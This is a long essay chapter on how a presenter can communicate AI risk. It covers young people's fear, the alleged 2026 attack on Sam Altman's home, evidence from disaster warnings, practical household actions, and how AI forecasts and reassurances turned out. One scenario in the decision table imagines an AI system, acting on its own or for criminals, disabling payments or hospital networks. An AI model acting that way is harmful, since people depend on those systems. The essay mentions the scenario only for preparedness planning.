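These figures don't show how much of the fear comes from warnings about AI. A graduate who can't find work might be afraid without ever having watched a video about extinction. People can also say that AI makes them afraid without being seriously distressed by it.

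In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. More than half agreed that humanity is doomed, and over 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Distress was greater among those who thought their government was responding badly. The survey can't establish what caused the distress, but it suggests that some of young people's fear comes from how adults respond to the danger. A presenter with teenage viewers should therefore mention the people working on the problem, even if she doubts they will succeed.

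### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious accusation against people who warn about extinction is that they inspired an attempted murder. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, gives the prosecution's account. At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a lit petrol bomb at Altman's property, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found kerosene on him and a document he had apparently written. It described killing or trying to kill Altman, listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and had a section on "our impending extinction".

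Within days, White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the San Francisco Standard that expressing some of these ideas publicly has consequences. NonZero Newsletter reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's posts and saw "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric".

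They have some evidence. A Substack account in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In December 2025, a post linked to him appeared on the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. It read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" (Fortune). Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the suspect also discussed with podcast hosts "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing an American health-insurance executive. He asked another campaign group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and says he then stopped posting.

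If the prosecution's account is right, extinction warnings shaped what he feared and whom he blamed, but it is much harder to show that he would have harmed nobody without them. His lawyer says he was in acute psychosis, and his parents said he had recently begun to have mental health problems. The warnings and psychosis could both have contributed, since someone losing touch with reality may build his fears out of whatever he has been reading. Company leaders, including Altman, have also said that AI could cause mass destruction, so blaming such warnings means blaming some of those leaders too.

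Anger about AI can also become dangerous when it isn't about extinction. Days earlier, somebody had fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a local data centre. Gibson found a note that read "No data centers". Police hadn't named a suspect or a motive.

Campaigners immediately condemned the attack on Altman. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had posted 34 messages in two years, had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. PauseAI argued that without peaceful movements, frightened people would be left isolated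 and desperate.

That argument resembles Witte's claim that fear needs a useful outlet. It is also convenient for PauseAI, and this case doesn't support it particularly well, because the suspect had known about a peaceful outlet for two years and never took part in its campaigns. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, gave a better answer. He didn't think the AI safety community was to blame, but he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and said preventing this takes continuous effort.

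Lehane also has an interest in the dispute, since his company, OpenAI, would benefit if its critics toned down their criticism. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, publicly objected to lumping all AI critics together as "doomers". Wolfe softened his criticism of Lehane after reading the full interview.

The courts have not settled any of this. The defendant pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson in May (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026), and he also faces federal charges. In June the police were looking for a woman they thought might have been an accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). At a hearing in July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyer was not pursuing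 that option at the time. His preliminary hearing was set for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). At that hearing a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, not what drove him. A presenter who mentions the case should check its current state first and call the claim about rhetoric an allegation.

She can still learn from it that a warning becomes more dangerous when the speaker names a few individuals as the killers of humanity and tells viewers that ordinary politics has already failed. She can criticise Altman's decisions as harshly as she likes without doing either.

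### Signs of fatalism in comments and messages

A presenter can look for fatalism in the replies to a video. The following examples are invented, and the readings of them are rules of thumb based on Witte's model and Janis and Feshbach's defensive reactions:

- "Well, we had a good run." People joke about frightening things, so a few of these mean little. If the top 50 comments are all like this, viewers probably accepted the threat and heard no response worth considering.
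- "They'll build it whatever we do." This may be a considered political opinion. It is more worrying when the video described a law or a pause and nobody mentions it.
- "Why should I bother finishing my degree?" The video may be about to change someone's life for the worse. A reply explaining how uncertain the dates are will help more than a cheerful one.
- "You're just doing this for money." This could be an attempt to control fear by attacking the speaker. It could also be a fair question about sponsorship, so she should answer it before diagnosing anyone.
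- "I haven't slept since I watched this." The viewer needs support more than another argument about probabilities. If he mentions harming himself, she should direct him to a crisis line.
- "Someone should finish what that guy started." She should remove it, report it to the platform and, if it sounds like a plan, tell the police.

"What can I do?" is a more hopeful comment because the person writing it still thinks a response is possible. But dozens of these comments suggest that the video described the threat without showing viewers how they could respond effectively.

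Comments don't show how a video affected viewers who coped by leaving. On YouTube, a creator can see when viewers stop watching, and a sharp drop when she starts discussing extinction may mean that people are avoiding the subject or that they are just bored. Comparing the drop with those in her earlier videos about other frightening subjects, such as cancer or earthquakes, would give her a better idea.

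Private messages deserve more attention than public comments, where people perform for each other. If three strangers write separately to say they have stopped making plans, she should add a pinned comment or re-edit the ending without waiting for a survey.

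## Telling people what they can do

A viewer who asks "What can I do?" about AI wants an answer that fits her own life, but nobody can tell her how or how fast AI will change it. Emergency managers have dealt with a simpler version of this problem for decades. They often have to tell people to act before anyone knows where a storm will land or whether a dam will hold.

### What makes a warning usable

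Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings about floods, chemical spills, nuclear accidents and similar dangers. They found that the wording of the message strongly affects whether people protect themselves. A usable warning covers five things:

- What may happen. "The dam may break" is too little. People need to know how high the water will be and how fast it will arrive.
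- Where it will happen, in terms local people recognise, such as street names. People who are safe should hear that too, and why.
- When it will happen, and how long people have to act.
- What to do, with a reason that makes sense. Most people ignore an instruction if nobody explains it.
- Who is giving the warning. A mixed group, such as a mayor, a scientist and the Red Cross, is the most believable.

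PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* still lists the same five. FEMA, the American emergency agency, also asks that warnings include the probability and likely size of the impact.

Advice about AI, such as "learn about AI", is often too vague to use. Mileti and Sorensen give "get to high ground" as an example of poor guidance, because people may disagree about what counts as high. They suggest something like "higher than the top of City Hall" instead.

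A presenter can cover all five points when she warns about fraud with cloned voices. It is harder with office jobs, because nobody knows the date and the "where" is a list of occupations. Mileti and Sorensen recommend saying firmly what nobody knows and then what to do anyway. In their earthquake example, officials admit that they can't tell which buildings will survive, but say that most people will be safer if they go home now. A presenter could tell accountants:

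"Nobody knows how soon AI will change your job, or how much. This month, take a task you finished last week, remove the client's details, and give it to an AI tool. Check its answer against yours. You'll find out which parts of your work it can already do, and where it makes mistakes."

Most people will check other sources and ask friends before they act, which the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) calls "milling". In past emergencies for which Mileti and Sorensen had figures, a median of 38% of the people warned heard first from someone they knew or met, rather than from an official alert. A presenter's advice will also spread by word of mouth, so viewers should be able to repeat it correctly to friends and family.

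They reject the idea that warnings must be short, because people in danger want all the information they can get. This finding probably doesn't apply to someone watching a science channel after work, who isn't in an emergency and may well leave if the advice takes ten minutes.

### Do warnings cause panic?

Officials often withhold bad news because they expect people to panic. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the company's representatives didn't tell the public or even government officials how serious it was, to "ease the level of panic and concern". Clarke (2002) argues in *Panic* that this fear is mostly unfounded. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told him that in nearly 700 field studies he could think of only "a very few marginal instances" of panic.

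In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in one room with three exits. When staff told them to leave, most queued calmly. Some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but only when smoke and fire came in. Clarke thinks more would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner. Mileti and Sorensen also conclude that panic is very rare. It takes an enclosed space, an obvious and immediate threat of death, and too few ways out.

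Researchers who spent decades looking for panic found very little of it, though Clarke acknowledges that nobody has done a full statistical survey of disasters. A presenter therefore has no good reason to hide a danger for fear of causing panic.

The research is less reassuring about slow decisions. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman, in *Four COVID-19 Emails to Four Journalists* (2020), defines panic as doing something harmful that you would never do if you weren't too upset to think straight. By that definition, a student who calmly leaves university because she has mistaken a guess about AI progress for a deadline isn't panicking. She has still made a bad decision, and studies of how people behave in burning buildings don't measure how often a video about AI leads to one.

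Sensible precautions can also cause problems when many people take them at once. Sandman regards queueing for face masks as a precaution rather than panic, but if everyone buys masks in the same week, nurses may run short. He wanted officials to warn people about likely shortages early so that they could stock up gradually.

### The first months of 2020

Early in the Covid outbreak, most experts thought the virus would probably keep spreading but didn't know how severe the pandemic would be. *Public health's share of the blame* (Sandman, 2020) argues that officials should have told people to prepare for hard times that might or might not come. Instead, they kept saying that the local risk was low. That was technically true, because few people in the area were infected yet, but they would never call the risk of flu low in October just because flu season hasn't started.

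Some people warned the public early. On 4 February Sandman published *Tell People Now that We Probably Can't Stop the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020), advice he had written for a blog aimed at business leaders. Later that month he and his regular co-author, Jody Lanard, complained that hardly any officials were telling the public how to get ready. MDedge reported that the epidemiologists Michael Osterholm and David Fisman backed them.

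The clearest official warning in the United States came on 25 February from Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). She said "disruption to everyday life might be severe" and that she had discussed it with her children that morning. Scientific American reported that she told parents to ask schools about plans for closures, businesses to consider remote work, and hospitals to consider treating more patients remotely.

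Share prices fell, President Trump was angry, and the CDC was rebuked. Sandman writes that Messonnier returned to the reassuring message within days. Meanwhile, Trump was promising that the virus would disappear "like a miracle", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *The Coronavirus Is a Pandemic, and We're Not Prepared*. On 28 February the head of the World Health Organization tweeted that the greatest enemy at that moment was "fear, rumours and stigma", not the virus.

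Sandman blames an unjustified fear of panic for most of this. He has more sympathy for officials' worry that they would look foolish if the outbreak fizzled out. They had warned loudly about bird flu in 2005 and swine flu a few years later, and neither became the disaster they feared.

He thinks governments, companies and households lost weeks of preparation because of the reassurance. He argues that when officials finally saw what was happening in Milan and New York, they swung to lockdowns even in places with few cases. He acknowledges that he isn't an epidemiologist, and many experts would dispute his view of the lockdowns. His account of the earlier messaging is more persuasive, but it is based on months of following the news, not a formal analysis, so it can't show how many people would have prepared if asked or how much trust the reassurance destroyed. Nearly two years into the pandemic,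 he was still writing about how officials could rebuild trust, in CIDRAP's *8 things US pandemic communicators still get wrong*.

### Telling people what they may feel and face

Sandman thought even Messonnier's warning was too abstract. She could have said, for example, that your sister might have to cancel her wedding. But he praised her for telling people that the advice would change as experts learned more, which makes a later change look less like a mistake.

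Sandman and Lanard use the term "adjustment reaction" for the moment when people realise that something bad is probably coming. They think it's better for people to go through it early, while there is still time to prepare. A speaker can help by admitting that the news is frightening. Sandman thinks "some of us are frightened" works better than "don't be frightened", because false reassurance leaves worried people alone with their fear.

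A presenter talking about AI and office work might say, "Your firm may not replace the two juniors who leave this spring. If that worries you, it worries me too." Viewers can picture that more easily than "labour market disruption", and she isn't claiming more than she knows.

When the outcome is uncertain, Sandman also suggests that a speaker give about equal attention to the most likely outcome and the worst one that isn't extremely unlikely, say which is which, and briefly mention how the danger might come to nothing. If in doubt, he says, she should err on the side of alarm, because people forgive an excessive warning more readily than a false reassurance. Mileti and Sorensen agree, reporting that people in hurricane areas put up with evacuation warnings even though 70% were false alarms.

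That advice suits an evacuation, which takes people away from home for a few nights. It is much riskier when people might respond by leaving university or spending their pensions. On AI, following the advice would also mean giving half of every video to human extinction, which many researchers don't consider extremely unlikely but which a household can do almost nothing to prepare for. A presenter can safely err on the side of alarm when she recommends a small, reversible step, but she needs much stronger evidence to recommend a major one.

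### Where the comparison with AI fails

Shumer compared AI in 2026 to Covid in February 2020, and Covid does show how officials can persuade themselves not to give a useful warning. But in 2020 experts had earlier pandemics to learn from and knew roughly how infections spread. Distancing and handwashing were likely to help whatever the details of the virus. Nobody has lived through an economy transformed by AI, and economists can't tell an accountant which occupation will be safe.

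The timing is different too. A pandemic warning in February was useful within weeks, so people could keep up their precautions until the danger arrived. If office work changes over ten years, a family that starts cancelling every holiday now will probably stop long before the ten years are over, or regret it.

During Covid there were also public bodies whose job was to warn people, even though many did it badly, while much of the evidence about the most advanced AI is in the hands of companies that sell it. In 2020 citizens could mostly only protect themselves and each other from a danger that had already arrived. They still have some chance to influence AI, including through elections, because companies and governments decide how fast to develop it and what to use it for.

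### Three futures and nine actions

A presenter who can't say what will happen can still work out how likely a change would have to be before an action makes sense. The calculation needs only what a person loses by acting if nothing changes, and what she gains by it if the change comes:

probability needed = loss if nothing changes ÷ (loss if nothing changes + gain if the change comes)

Suppose that leaving university would cost a student $200,000 in lifetime earnings if the job market stays much as it is, but would save her $50,000 in fees and lost time if her degree becomes worthless. (Both figures are invented.) Leaving makes financial sense only if she is more than 80% sure (200 ÷ 250) that her degree will become worthless. Now suppose a family spends five minutes, worth about $2 to them, agreeing on a password that could save them $2,000 in a fraud. This is worth doing if the chance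 that the password will save them that money is more than about one in a thousand.

The table below applies the same thinking to three possible futures, more than one of which could happen. It does not assign them probabilities. In the first, AI tools improve but employers take ten years or more to reorganise work around them. In the second, employers cut or stop filling a large share of office jobs within about three years. In the third, an AI system, acting on its own or for criminals, disables something people depend on, such as card payments or a hospital network, for a week or two.

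| Action | Slow adoption | Fast disruption of office work | Severe AI-caused incident | Cost if the change never comes | Worth taking in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household: build up savings | Covers a broken car or boiler | Buys time to look for work | Covers a late wage payment | Spending postponed, but the money is still there | Yes, if the household can afford it |
| Household: agree a family password and call back on a known number | Stops some voice fraud | Same | More useful, because fake messages follow bad news | A few minutes | Yes |
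| Household: keep some cash, a week's food and medicine, and phone numbers on paper | Useful in a storm or power cut | Little extra use | Very useful | A little money and cupboard space | Yes, on a small scale |
| Worker: test AI on real tasks for an hour a week | Shows which tools save time | Shows which tasks are exposed | Shows what would stop if the tools failed | About 50 hours a year | Yes, for most people who work at a computer |
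| Worker: ask the employer how it plans to use AI | Prevents surprises | Gives earlier notice | Shows whether there is a backup plan | One slightly awkward meeting | Yes |
| Worker: retrain for another occupation | Rarely needed | Helps only if the new job lasts | Little use | Fees and months of income | No, unless the new job is attractive anyway |
| Student: leave university | Usually a loss | Might save money, might remove a useful qualification | No use | Possibly a degree and years of higher pay | No |
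| Citizen: ask a representative for a specific rule or benefit | Improves ordinary policy | Could protect people who lose work | Could require companies to report incidents early | Half an hour | Yes, if the policy is worth having anyway |
| Citizen: join a campaign | Depends on its demands | Could win help for workers | Could win safety rules beforehand | Time, and perhaps a bad law | Only if you agree with its demands |

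Six of the nine actions are worth taking in all three futures, and none of them depends on a date. For the costly ones, a presenter can suggest a trigger instead of a deadline. A paralegal might decide now that if her firm stops hiring juniors for a year, she will find out what a course in another field costs. That way she doesn't have to guess when the hiring will stop or make the decision in the week she loses her job.

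### What common advice achieves

The most popular advice is to learn the tools. Shumer recommends a $20-a-month subscription and experimenting for an hour a day for six months. He promises that this will put you ahead of almost everyone, and that the first person to bring AI-assisted work to a meeting will be the most valuable one there. But he says the advantage disappears once everybody catches on. The essay's tens of millions of readers can't all be early, so this can't be much of a plan for them as a group.

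There's also little evidence that chatbots raised their users' pay in the first years they were available. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours worked. Those chatbots were far weaker than today's agents, so the result may be out of date. Spending an hour a week with the tools still makes sense as a way to learn what they can do, but that is a more modest promise than Shumer's.

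The evidence for saving is better. The Urban Institute, an American think tank, reported in 2016 that after a loss of income, families with as little as $250 to $749 in savings were less likely to be evicted or miss a bill than families with less. This doesn't prove that the savings were the reason, since families who manage to save may differ in other ways. Saving also takes a long time. A household that spends $2,500 a month and saves $100 a month needs more than two years to cover one month without pay.

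Retraining has a mixed record. In 2018 David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 evaluations of programmes for the unemployed, including training programmes. On average the programmes did almost nothing for employment in the first year and helped more after two or three. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) found much better results for a few American programmes that screened applicants and trained them for jobs local employers wanted to fill. Participants earned 14% to 39% more in the year after training. But some of those programmes prepared people for entry-level computing jobs, which AI may affect early. Shumer warns that AI is also getting better at whatever people retrain for, so advice to retrain is only useful if it names a job and an employer who is hiring.

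Shumer says that good grades and a good college lead to the jobs most exposed to AI, though he doesn't tell anyone to leave university. In 2024, full-time American workers with a bachelor's degree earned about 50% more than those who had started college and not finished. Some of that gap exists because people who finish differ from those who don't, and AI could shrink it. A student with serious doubts can ask about a leave of absence, which she can reverse.

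Contacting a representative can influence their vote. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Few people were spending money to defeat that bill, though, and an AI bill can face well-funded opponents. A presenter can say that a specific request from several constituents sometimes changes a vote, but can't promise that it will.

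Campaigns are harder to test because nobody can assign protests at random. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) got around this by comparing places where it rained on the day of the first big Tea Party rallies in 2009 with places where it stayed dry. The dry places had larger crowds, later gave Republicans more votes, and had representatives who voted more conservatively. So attending rallies can matter, at least for a movement with a party ready to act on its demands. Someone who joins an AI campaign should check its goal, which could be anything from a reporting rule to a worldwide ban.

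### Whose job is it to prepare?

All the advice in Shumer's Fortune essay is for individuals, and none of it involves asking a government or an employer to do anything. Critics of this kind of advice say it makes individuals responsible for a problem that companies created and only governments can manage. A cleaner with no savings can't get through mass unemployment by budgeting, and she may blame herself if she tries and fails.

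Personal advice can also weaken support for public action. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments on climate policy. When they offered people a measure that enrolled households in green energy by default, support for a carbon tax fell. People apparently hoped the easier measure would be enough, because the effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little it would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. The same could happen with AI. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups already thought it was up to them to retrain, and a video that offers only career tips would reinforce that belief.

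One argument for suggesting actions is that people will stop paying attention if there is nothing they can do themselves. Sandman, a consultant, puts this as "action binds anxiety", and also recommends giving people decisions to make and ways to help each other. This is his judgement, not a measured result, but Mileti and Sorensen also consider it inadequate to describe a risk without telling people how to protect themselves. A viewer who has asked her employer one question about AI will also probably listen more closely when a politician promises to help workers.

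Both sides have a point, and a presenter can satisfy much of the objection by saying how little each personal step achieves. She can also choose steps that put pressure on institutions. When Messonnier told parents to ask their schools about closures, the parents got information, and a school that had no plan found out that it needed one. On AI, she could say:

"Savings will help you through a bad month, but they won't replace a career. You can ask your employer which jobs it expects to change, and your union, if you have one, what it's negotiating. You can also ask your representative who will support people if a lot of office jobs disappear at the same time. If none of them has an answer, that's useful to know, and you can ask again later."

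## Correcting the record when a warning or a reassurance proves wrong

A presenter who covers AI for a few years will get something wrong. Mileti and Sorensen found that people in hurricane areas tolerate many false alarms, so one mistake may not do her much harm. Later research on tornadoes suggests that repeated mistakes can do a lot of harm.

### What false alarms do

In their 2009 paper *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After controlling for other known differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between a typical area and one in the worst sixth, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32%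 higher.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The real share of false alarms in someone's county didn't predict whether that person took shelter. Lim and colleagues note that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely, not less, to take shelter. Other survey research has found that a county's real record does affect how people respond, so the question isn't settled. Surveys also depend on people describing their own behaviour accurately. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties instead, but didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning.

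*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which 354 participants decided repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads overnight. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated before a freeze brought a much larger penalty. A computer aid gave advice, with more false alarms for some groups than others. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference, but adding the probability of a freeze led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

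Warning people less often has drawbacks too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters now want stronger evidence before they issue a warning. They raise fewer false alarms, but they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the two effects on casualties roughly cancel out. A presenter who waits for certainty before mentioning a danger also reduces false alarms, at the risk of warning people too late or not at all.

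Many warnings about AI are more like dated predictions of climate catastrophe than tornado warnings, which expire within an hour or so. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) examined 79 such climate predictions made since 1970, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty, and these tended to get more search results. On average, predictions from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away, and later ones 21.

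Rode and Fischbeck think that such failures undermine trust in climate science, but they counted predictions and didn't measure trust. The record was also bound to look bad, because nobody would be around to check a correct prediction of the end of the world. A list of failed predictions therefore can't show whether the danger is real. Their advice that forecasters regularly make smaller, shorter-term predictions is still sensible, because people could then learn how accurate each forecaster is before hearing the big claims.

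### Four ways a forecast can end

When the date of a forecast passes, a presenter has to work out what happened before she can correct it.

Sometimes the predicted event doesn't happen. Before the 2024 elections, many people warned that AI-generated fakes would flood voters with convincing lies. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections involved no attempt to deceive. They also concluded that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. A presenter who gave this warning should say that the prediction was wrong and be more cautious before the next election.

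A warning can look foolish because people prevented the event. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, few serious failures followed, and many people decided that the warnings had been a hoax. But the fault was real, and a hospital computer in Sheffield that still had it miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Still, Italy and South Korea spent far less on repairs and also escaped disaster, so some of the money was probably wasted.

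AI may soon provide a similar case. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Anthropic has since announced a delay of at least six weeks. If 2027 ends without such an AI, campaigners will be tempted to say that the slowdown worked. A six-week delay could explain an arrival in early 2028, but not in 2032.

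A forecast can also come true late. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, counts this as a miss. Yet by 2026, according to Amodei, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, thinks this kind of delay is typical of forecasts by AI company leaders. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

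Calling a wrong forecast "late" can become an excuse, though. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Even if the forecast eventually comes true, a student who avoided radiology because of it has already missed years of a good career.

Finally, the event may happen after a presenter has told people it wouldn't. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof, and that could take years. A presenter who had repeated Marcus's view should correct it now and say that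 the biggest result still needs checking.

### How AI 2027's forecasts turned out

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues told a detailed story in which AI surpasses people during 2027. They made it concrete so that others could check it, and in February 2026 they graded it themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

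The scenario predicted that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. They reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The authors graded their own predictions strictly. Averaging all 15 individually would have given a pace of 0.75, but seven concerned computing power, so they averaged by category and reported the lower figure that resulted. They also disclosed an error in a chart they had shared. AI's 80% time horizon on coding tasks was growing on schedule compared with the corrected curve (1.04), but well behind the curve they had shared (0.66). The lower number is the fairer grade because it uses the curve readers saw.

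They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, but that judgment is harder to verify. One reader complained that they had never defined "frequently" when describing how often companies would update their models.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of that rise may come from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 test scores, including the SWE-bench miss. They admitted they had wrongly expected the Chinese government to have consolidated the country's AI projects by then. Their biggest error was about how important the public would consider AI, and they wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. They may be right, but forecasters can excuse almost any miss by changing the measure afterward. Naam, who compares the scenario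 with real work inside AI companies, gives it a far worse grade.

Most people will remember only the date in the title of AI 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts, but Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A forecaster can think one year likelier than any other and still expect the event to come later. In November 2025, the authors added a note about this to the top of the original page. That was the right place for the note, but they added it more than seven months after publication.

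The note didn't prevent confusion. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, and some compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but acknowledged that it hadn't made the comparable figures easy to find.

Kokotajlo's median really had moved, to the end of 2030. His forecasts moved earlier again in April, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. By November he and his colleagues were back to 2027. The forecasts concern slightly different milestones, but a casual follower would have heard 2027, then 2030, then 2027 again. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, so viewers shouldn't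 plan around the latest date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks people should prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving that year.

### How the reassurances turned out

Sceptics deserve the same treatment. In January 2022 LeCun said on a podcast that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Language models were answering that question correctly within about a year. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, and a year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable than its predecessor. Marcus can fairly reply that much of the article was about reliability, which is still a problem, but the title implied that progress was about to stall.

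A reassurance can be true and still go out of date quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best AI model scored about 0.5%. A presenter could have made a video citing that score to show what AI couldn't do. By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software, and the video would have needed a correction.

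Forecasters who weren't trying to reassure anyone also expected slower progress. Todd reports that most members of one forecasting panel thought AI would have an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that level in April. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

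His claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is a little too strong. The AI Futures Project cites a 2025 survey in which forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the best model reached 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. People can overestimate progress on one measure and underestimate it on another, so a presenter should correct the particular claim she made without declaring the optimists or the sceptics right overall.

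Sceptics have done better on the economy. Todd says AI hasn't yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. That forecast looks reasonable so far, though it has about eight years to run. At the start of 2025 Marcus predicted, largely correctly, that companies would hype AI agents all year and that the agents would stay unreliable. *AI 2027* had also predicted unreliable agents, and its authors graded that prediction as broadly accurate.

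Lateness has to count equally against campaigners and sceptics. If a campaigner can't claim success for a disaster that arrives ten years after her date, a sceptic who said in 2022 that AI progress was stalling can't claim success if it slows in 2028.

### How to correct a forecast

A presenter can do much of the work before she publishes anything:

1. Write down what would count against the claim. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, states what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. It also helps to describe a near miss. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects AI to make research engineering at the leading companies perhaps twice as fast by then, and explains that this wouldn't make Anthropic's prediction true.
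2. Set a review date and publish it with the claim. Check sooner if something important happens. Cotra graded her predictions for 2026 five months early, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had assumed that one of them, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had clearly failed. When she checked, the result was more ambiguous.
3. Publish the correction where the same people will see it. For a video, that means the next video as well as a pinned comment and the description of the old one. If the old title is now false, change it.
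4. Say what happened instead and what is still true. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire, including a false report that flammable materials had caused it. Many readers went on blaming those materials after a correction, but fewer did so when the correction gave another cause.
5. Tell viewers whether to change anything they did because of the claim. Someone who put off a course because of a failed warning needs to hear that she can start it.

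A forecast without a number is hard to correct. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. If neither has happened by May 2027, he won't necessarily have been wrong. Even if he had said 20%, that would have meant an 80% chance that neither would happen.

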